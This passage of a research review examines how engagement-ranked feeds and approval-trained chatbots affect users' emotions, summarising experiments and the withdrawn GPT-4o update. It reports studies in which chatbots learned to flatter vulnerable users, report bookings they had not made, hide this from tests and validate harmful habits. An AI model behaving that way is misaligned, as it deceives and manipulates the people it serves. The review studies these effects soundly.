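| Experiment | Change to the feed | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues, Facebook, 1 week | Fewer positive or negative posts | Emotional words people wrote | Changes of up to 0.02 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook, 5 extra weeks | No feed | Reported mood over four weeks | 0.060 SD better |
| Allcott and colleagues, Instagram, 5 extra weeks | No feed | Reported mood over four weeks | 0.041 SD better, less certain |
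| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 1 week | Hostile posts moved down | Anger while scrolling | 5 points lower out of 100 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 1 week | Hostile posts moved down | Emotions over the past week | No significant change |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Ranking off | Political attitudes | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 7 weeks | Ranking on | Low wellbeing | 0.033 SD worse, not significant |
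| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 7 weeks | Ranking off | Low wellbeing | 0.010 SD worse, not significant |

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on anger when they asked people during scrolling, but not when they asked them after the experiment about the past week. Only the experiments that removed the whole platform found a change in people's mood over several weeks, and it was small. Gauthier and colleagues ran the only experiment that combined a real platform's ranking with a measure of general wellbeing, but it was too small to detect an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook.

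### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would change only the platform's ranking and ask people about their mood. It would need far more participants than Gauthier and colleagues had. As a rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations (SD). That is 6,400 people per group for 0.05 SD and 40,000 for 0.02 SD. A platform could easily recruit that many people, which would be difficult for a university.

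The experiment would also need to run for much longer than seven weeks. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms keep a group of users on the old design for at least 12 months after each change, and publish the combined results. This would show whether a small effect grows or fades, if the platform measured mood as well as activity. The experiment should include new users, because they don't yet follow accounts that the algorithm suggested. Researchers should also plan in advance to analyse the results separately for young women on Instagram and for people who were already depressed or anxious, since an average can hide a large effect on a few people.

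*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that trials that randomly assign individuals are poorly suited to measuring effects that spread through a society. Emotional language seems to spread between friends, so a person whose feed has not changed may still pick up a mood from people whose feeds have. Changing the ranking for whole regions would capture more of this spread, and the researchers could add the mood survey to the regional experiment on creators.

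If people with an engagement-ranked feed ended the year within 0.02 SD of those with a chronological one, and no vulnerable group did noticeably worse, that would largely refute the claim that ranking causes lasting emotional harm. If people with the ranked feed ended the year 0.06 SD worse off, the harm from ranking alone would be about as large as the benefit of five weeks away from Facebook.

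## Whether chatbots trained on user approval learn to exploit emotion

Users show approval of a chatbot by rating a reply highly, continuing the conversation or coming back the next day. If the replies that win approval from an upset person are often bad for them, training on approval will make such replies more common, even if no one intends it.

### A reward for keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on users' behaviour instead of paying annotators to compare replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. For each user message, the chatbot wrote several candidate replies, usually four, and the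 app showed the one the reward model rated most engaging.

This method made conversations up to 70% longer. A 30-day experiment compared three reward models with the same chatbot working without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
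| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the last row corresponds to about 13% being active. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on whether people came back, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between continuing a session and deciding to begin one. When the app chose replies that were likely to earn the top rating of four stars, conversations grew by only 1.2%, which could easily be due to chance.

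Irvine and colleagues experimented on real users, so their study is good evidence that rewarding engagement increases it. It is weak evidence about emotion, because they didn't report how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones. The chosen replies may have been funnier, more flattering or more dramatic. Chai also left the chatbot itself unchanged, whereas Meta later trained its AI characters on similar predictions.

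### How training amplifies agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* identifies when training on people's preferences increases it.

Suppose a user writes that a friend hasn't replied since yesterday and so must hate them. Some of the starting model's replies agree, and others question the conclusion. Raters may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the mistaken belief, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. Training then changes the probability of each reply according to its score:

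new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", as the probabilities must still be scaled to add up to 1. β is the strength of the training, which is larger when developers set a smaller penalty for moving away from the starting model. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher among agreeing replies than among the others. If training is light, the condition is that agreeing replies have the higher average score.

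The table shows what happens if the starting model agrees in 20% of its replies, all agreeing replies have the same score, and all other replies share a different score.

| Score of agreeing replies | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point higher than the others | 40% | 65% |
| The same | 20% | 20% |
| 1 point lower | 8% | 3% |

The agreeing replies have a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and the others have a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the agreeing replies make up 0.54 / 1.34 = 40% of the total. A one-point lead means raters prefer the agreeing reply 73% of the time.

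The effect also depends on the starting model's confidence. If it agreed only 1% of the time, a one-point lead with β = 1 would raise agreement to just 2.7%. Training can therefore change replies most where the starting model is less certain. Such uncertainty is probably more common about a friend's motives than about the shape of the Earth.

Strong training can make agreement more common even when agreeing replies score lower on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies score 0.4 points higher than non-agreeing replies, while the other 10% are so fawning that they score 4.6 points lower. Agreeing replies then score 0.1 points lower on average. Very light training would reduce agreement slightly, but training with β = 1 would raise it from 20% to about 25%. It would remove nearly all the fawning replies that raters notice and make the smoother agreeing replies more common.

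The paper's experiments support the basic prediction. The researchers took a set of factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where scores favoured it, and less common on the others.

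In principle, developers can cancel the effect by subtracting points from replies that agree with a false belief. In the first row of the table, a penalty of one point would hold agreement at 20%. But developers need software that can detect when a user is wrong and when a reply endorses the mistake, and a model in training may learn to exploit that software's errors.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

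The formula does not specify how much real raters favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this in three collections of human preferences between pairs of replies, which developers use for training. In many pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, the paper's figures imply that people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third.

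Strong training can still turn a weak preference into a large change. For the user with the silent friend, a 59% preference would raise agreement from 20% to 26% with β = 1, and to 42% with β = 3. But the 59% includes many cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the common explanation that human feedback simply trains models to flatter.

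The collections differed most when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, where researchers recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable reply lost slightly more often than it won. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a message also judges the replies. These results fit the conjecture, although the collections also differ in their users and questions. If the conjecture is correct, thumbs-up buttons are a particularly risky source of training data, because the person pressing the button always wrote the message.

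Replacing human raters with an AI doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using scores from another AI, which followed written criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded replies that validated the user's views. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of its replies after training on criteria that emphasised a value, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria that emphasised its opposite. For supportiveness alone, the gap was 6 percentage points. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

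### Learning which users to flatter

Even if most users dislike flattery, some may reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from such a mix of users. They started with a small model that already behaved safely in most cases, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to write more replies like those rated thumbs-up and fewer like those rated thumbs-down.

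They used four settings:

- The user describes a personal problem and wants approval for a harmful habit.
- The user asks the chatbot to book something, and the booking system fails where the user can't see it.
- The user is unsure whether to do something risky and asks for advice.
- The user asks a political question that reveals their opinion.

At first, all the simulated users could give high ratings to bad replies. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging harmful habits, reporting bookings it hadn't made, leaving out risks and agreeing with extreme opinions. Larger models from another family also learned harmful behaviour.

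To test whether a chatbot would learn bad behaviour that only some users reward, the researchers made a few users in the personal-problem setting susceptible and had the rest reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and approved of their harmful wishes, while it advised everyone else appropriately.

In an invented example, 980 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up to 80% of honest replies and 40% of flattering ones. The other 20 give one to 30% of honest replies and 90% of flattering ones. Training on approval therefore favours a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and flatters only the 20.

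| Policy | Thumbs-up from 980 users | Thumbs-up from 20 users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Flatters everyone | 392 | 18 | 410 |
| Flatters only the 20 | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Flattering every user would sharply lower approval, but flattering only the few who like it produces the highest overall approval. An A/B test would show approval rising from 79.0% to 80.2%, which the developers might reasonably take for a small improvement.

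The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated had to give up clicks early in a session to gain more later, whereas susceptible users rewarded the chatbot immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but this was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harmful behaviour.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

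Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not detect the change. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. The safety examples improved some test scores but did little to fix the behaviour. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so reading the reasoning might not have exposed the problem.

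These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers specified which of them would reward bad advice. In the main experiment, the susceptible users' background information implied that they were gullible or over-dependent, but the chatbot still learned to target them when that information was less explicit. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users reward bad advice, which seems likely. But the simulation can't show how large that fraction is, or whether a chatbot could identify those users from their messages.

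### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update is the best-documented case in a real product. The company finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

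OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, more recent data and an added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

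A thumbs signal that is harmless in one mixture can make training favour flattery after a small change in weights. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

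OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the new version because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said that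 the company wanted to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it also tracked return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

Her answer is the revealed-preference argument, but this episode fits it poorly. The update brought more people back, yet OpenAI withdrew it within days. Defenders could reply that less vocal users may have enjoyed the update. But OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests lacked the signals needed to detect the problem.

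The episode doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Fortune (2025) reported a claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator that the system prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". If so, that instruction may have caused part of the problem. OpenAI's first remedy, changing the system prompt, is consistent with this.

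The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima describes how the company trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of users' choices between two replies. People involved said that colleagues credited the model with large increases in daily users. Another Journal article, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that early versions trained heavily on such choices improved little on tests of science or reasoning, so users apparently preferred them for something other than greater competence.

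OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. In October, though, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026. It cited dwindling traffic, but people briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

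### Warmth, sadness and withheld criticism

A developer that rewards approval may get a warmer chatbot, as Meta did with its AI characters. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of warmth alone. They took chatbot replies from real conversations, made them warmer without changing the content, and trained five models on them. They then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

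Warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models was wider when the user's message included certain other material:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| The user says they feel sad | 11.9 points |
| The user states a mistaken belief | 11 points |
| The user expresses an emotion and a mistaken belief | 12.1 points |

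Anger and happiness did not significantly widen the gap in errors between the warm and original models, so the models were not reacting to just any emotional message. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Errors after this training ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, which suggests that warmth, not the extra training, caused the warm models' added errors. Warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports smaller, less consistent losses of accuracy when two models were told to be warm through their system prompts.

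These models learned from rewritten text, not from user ratings. The experiment therefore shows what may happen if training on approval makes a chatbot warmer, but not that such training caused the errors. The researchers suspect the link between warmth and errors comes from human writing, where people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other.

A user's mood can affect ordinary models too. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models Reddit posts describing the poster's behaviour in a conflict. They first asked each model to comment on the poster's actions, then sent it the same post as if the user had written it. When the models addressed the user directly, between 28% and 46% of their critical judgements disappeared. Part of that drop may not be due to sycophancy, because the first prompt asked for an opinion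 and the second did not.

The next comparison avoids this difficulty, because only a note about the user's recent mood changed. When the note said the user had been lonely, models withheld an average of 12.9 percentage points more of their critical judgements. The increase was 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 points for joy, so most of the softening occurred with any mood and a smaller part was specific to loneliness. On a second set of posts, which expressed unpopular opinions, models told of a negative mood rarely switched to agreeing. They more often avoided taking a position, so a test that measures only agreement would miss much of the change. Li and colleagues tested finished models, so they can't tell which part of the training was responsible.

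Giving a chatbot more information about its user can have a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user before that user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points across 14 models. A profile of someone else made little difference. A chatbot trained to be curious about its user, such as the one Wan and colleagues built, would gather this kind of information.

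Models varied widely, however. In the profile experiment, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. These differences suggest that developers can avoid much of the problem, even though most chatbots are trained partly on human preferences.

### An experiment on the reward signal

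The evidence from deployed products comes from Chai and OpenAI. In the Chai study, researchers changed only the reward but didn't study emotion. OpenAI's model gave emotionally harmful replies, but the company had changed several things at once. Williams and colleagues isolated the reward's effect and observed harmful replies, but their users were simulated. The studies of warmth, mood and profiles tested real models outside any product, using messages researchers had prepared.

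A company with a large chatbot could close this gap using conversations it already has. It would train several copies of one starting model on the same conversations with different rewards. One reward would come from independent raters, one from users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and one from whether users returned the next day. Every copy would have the same system prompt. The company would then send every copy the same test messages, so no vulnerable person would need to talk to any of them. The messages would come in pairs that were identical except that one contained a sign of loneliness or distress. Experts would judge whether each reply served the user, without knowing which copy had written it.

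The test would need many messages from the kinds of user who might reward bad advice. If these users sent 2% of the messages, and the rate of harmful validation in replies to them rose from 10% to 60%, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point. The company should also train each copy at several values of β, since the formula predicts that a bias in the reward usually has a larger effect as β increases.

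If training on user approval teaches chatbots to exploit emotion, copies of a model trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or on return visits would validate distressed users more than a copy trained on independent raters' judgments, and the gap would widen with stronger training. If every copy softened its replies to distressed users equally, the starting model would be the more likely cause, and changing the reward would do little to fix the problem.

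## How engaging chatbots affect their users

Researchers can study how training changes a chatbot's replies without showing them to vulnerable people. To learn how the replies affect people, they need volunteers to talk to a chatbot and report how they feel, preferably for weeks. Before their main trial in 2025, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, and found that about a third had already turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. 4% did so every day. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were much more popular for this than companion apps.

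### Engaging and neutral versions of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions: text, a neutral, professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also randomised the topic. Some people received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the rest could talk about anything.

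People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. But the revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences).

By contrast, the first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text who used the chatbot for the same amount of time. Holding time constant undermines this comparison because the chatbot's version affected how long people used it. Ten minutes a day was further above the average for text than for the engaging voice, so people who used text for that long may have been unusually lonely. That would make voice look beneficial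 even if it had no effect.

The trial could have missed a small effect. By the rule of thumb of 16/d² people per group, three groups of about 327 can reliably detect a difference as small as 0.22 SD. The researchers adjusted for people's loneliness at the start, which closely predicted their loneliness at the end, so the real threshold may have been nearer 0.1 SD, still larger than the 0.060 SD benefit of leaving Facebook. Dropout was also high. According to a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the team recruited 2,539 people, so only 39% finished. Anyone who quit because the chatbot made them miserable would be missing from the results.

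By the end of the trial, participants as a whole were slightly less lonely but saw slightly less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, had less contact with others, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This is only a correlation, because people chose how far to go beyond the required five minutes a day, and one averaged almost 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't solve this, because the breakup came later.

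An engaging design could still cause harm by increasing use. Among the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common combination was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. The trial shows that design affects how long people talk, but it doesn't show that the extra time makes them lonely.

### How few people use ChatGPT emotionally

OpenAI's researchers also used software to search more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The vast majority of conversations contained none, according to *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Even among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, any given cue rarely or never appeared in most people's conversations. The cues appeared regularly only for the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they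 appeared in more than half of their conversations.

If a chatbot lowered the wellbeing of 1% of its users by 0.5 SD and had no effect on the rest, average wellbeing across all users would fall by 0.005 SD, which is too small for any chatbot trial so far to detect.

Phang and colleagues also collected 4,076 survey responses. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among heavy users, but those who did had more emotional conversations with it. Heavy users did not generally become more emotional over time. A small group did, and others became less so, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused these changes.

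The two studies also show that comparing people who chose different products can mislead. On the live platform, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the chatbot's messages contained more of these cues in text than in voice. Much of the gap on the platform may therefore reflect who chooses to talk aloud to ChatGPT and what they talk about.

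### Adjusting how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, came closest to testing whether an emotionally appealing chatbot creates attachment without improving people's lives. They took the open model Llama-3.1-70B and varied how much it behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. At one extreme it joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, while at the other it was formal and distant.

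A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer before producing each word. The researchers calculated another list of numbers, a "steering vector", and added it at one intermediate layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

To find the vector, the researchers built about 16,000 training examples, each containing a friendly reply and a distant one. They then searched for a vector that made the friendly reply more likely when added and the distant reply more likely when subtracted. The multiplier λ scales the vector, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as normal. Each participant in the trials had a model with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

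The researchers could have asked for the same behaviour in a system prompt, but users can persuade a model to ignore its prompt. When simulated users asked prompted models to change their manner partway through a conversation, the models' scores for seeking a relationship moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 points for strongly steered models. Another 297 people confirmed that adjusting the steering changed how friendly the model seemed without making it much less coherent.

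The dial also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used. People with a friendlier model were therefore probably also talking to a more flattering one, and the trials can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their assigned model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. More than 90% of those who started completed the final session. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again a month later.

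### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. They usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. To measure wanting, they asked people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations had finished.

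Over the whole month, people rated the friendlier models (λ above 0) 7.4 points out of 100 more engaging than the colder ones (λ below 0) and 5.4 points more likeable, but no more helpful. In the first session, the friendlier models led by 11 points on engagement. Their engagement ratings then fell by 0.17 points per session while those of the colder models rose by 0.19, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points each time. By the twentieth session, the lead was about 4 points. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings of first conversations would therefore overestimate the lasting effect of friendliness on engagement almost threefold.

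Wanting did not fade in the same way. People with friendlier models felt 6 points sadder than people with colder models when the week's conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster. By the end they were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later. People's sense that the model understood them declined in every group, and fastest with the friendlier models.

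Most of the growth in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. Some of it may have been regret that an enjoyable, paid study was ending. People with cold models would feel that regret too, so it can't easily explain the gap between the groups, but it makes the rise over time weaker evidence of a growing urge.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers added a behavioural test, which only partly supported the questionnaire results. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They had reported much more sadness at parting than those who skipped it. Moderately friendly models received the most goodbyes, but the coldest model also received many, so there was no significant difference overall between the friendlier and colder models. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse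 afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other settings.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they regard as a warning sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. Some people would show it by chance because answers drift from week to week, so the difference between groups is more informative. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 25% of people with friendlier models and 21% of people with colder ones showed the pattern, or one extra person for every 23 who used a friendlier model. The difference was larger, at one extra person in 11, between people who discussed personal matters with a friendlier model and those who discussed politics with a colder one. The researchers identified the pattern from participants' ratings and did not diagnose anyone with an addiction.

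### The most appealing dose

Engagement ratings, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked when friendliness was set to λ = 0.5. People liked the friendliest model less, perhaps because displays of feeling from a machine become unsettling.

A developer pursuing engagement targets could reach that setting without trying to create attachment. Suppose a company makes its chatbot a little friendlier, keeps the change if users find the new version more engaging, and repeats this. If the curve holds for its users, the company will stop near λ = 0.5, where attachment is also strongest. The researchers compared their dial with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28. Models had also become more relationship-seeking each year. This doesn't prove that engagement targets caused the trend, since developers may have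 wanted friendlier products for other reasons.

Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants clearly noticed when a model remembered them, but this made no difference to how much they liked it or to their wellbeing. Memory shifted their view of the model from tool towards friend by only 3 points out of 100, compared with 14 for friendliness. This suggests that, for a curious chatbot, gathering facts about a user may matter less emotionally than how it uses them.

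### No measurable gain in wellbeing

The friendlier models improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the colder ones immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, there was no detectable difference in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (estimate 0.00 SD, 95% range −0.05 to +0.05). The estimated difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social contact, was +0.04 SD (95% range −0.02 to +0.10).

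These ranges are narrow enough that a loss of emotional health as large as the gain from leaving Facebook lies just outside them. A month of short conversations with a friendly chatbot is therefore unlikely to harm people that much on average. It is equally unlikely to improve their emotional health by that much, so their growing attachment did not reflect a measurable improvement.

The topic of conversation made more difference than the model's manner. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that talking about politics helped, while talking about personal matters had no effect. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that people who discussed personal matters missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned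 people between the two trials.

The trial was a fair test of friendliness, but it was poorly suited to studying heavy use because it fixed the length of the conversations. Twenty ten-minute conversations add up to 200 minutes, whereas the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial spent about 770 minutes with the chatbot over four weeks. People who want a chatbot more would normally use it more, but participants in this trial could not. The trial also drew on the general population, so it provides little evidence about people in crisis.

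### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also affect its user's relationships with other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of general requests for advice, and the models endorsed it far more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of the harmful acts described to them, which included deception and forgery.

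The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be an average of differences in percentage points, because a relative increase can't be calculated from the Reddit community's rate of 0%.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows the difference between the approving and disapproving versions on a scale of 1 to 7.

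| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a reply that took their side. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor telling people that a human had written it made a significant difference to these judgements.

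Participants nevertheless trusted the approving version more and rated its replies as better. They were 13% more willing to return to it, so a company that optimised for return visits would have reason to keep it. But Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions straight after one conversation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier models lost more than half their appeal over twenty sessions, and the appeal of flattery might also fade.

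The experiments had no neutral version, so they can't show how much of each gap came from approval making people stubborn and how much from disapproval making them contrite. The researchers considered neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and for them the disapproving chatbot gave the worse advice. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

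### Relief in the short term and loneliness over a year

The best evidence in favour of companion apps is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. They found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and another person may not be available to someone alone at midnight. The experiment supports the defenders' claim that people can return to a chatbot because it helps them.

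A trial at the University of British Columbia, described in SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), had less encouraging results. For two weeks, researchers had nearly 300 first-term students either text a fellow student they didn't know, talk daily to a chatbot designed to be a supportive friend, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

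With about 100 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for how lonely people were at the start, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. But the results of the two experiments are compatible if talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness for an evening without changing the circumstances that cause it, while texting a stranger may give a student a friend within two weeks.

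The longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to turn to chatbots more, according to Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article for the maker of a wellbeing app. Loneliness and chatbot use could therefore reinforce each other. The order of events makes it harder to argue that loneliness simply came first, but something else could still cause both. For example, a person who loses a job may start talking to a chatbot straight away, then grow lonelier over the following months as they lose touch with colleagues.

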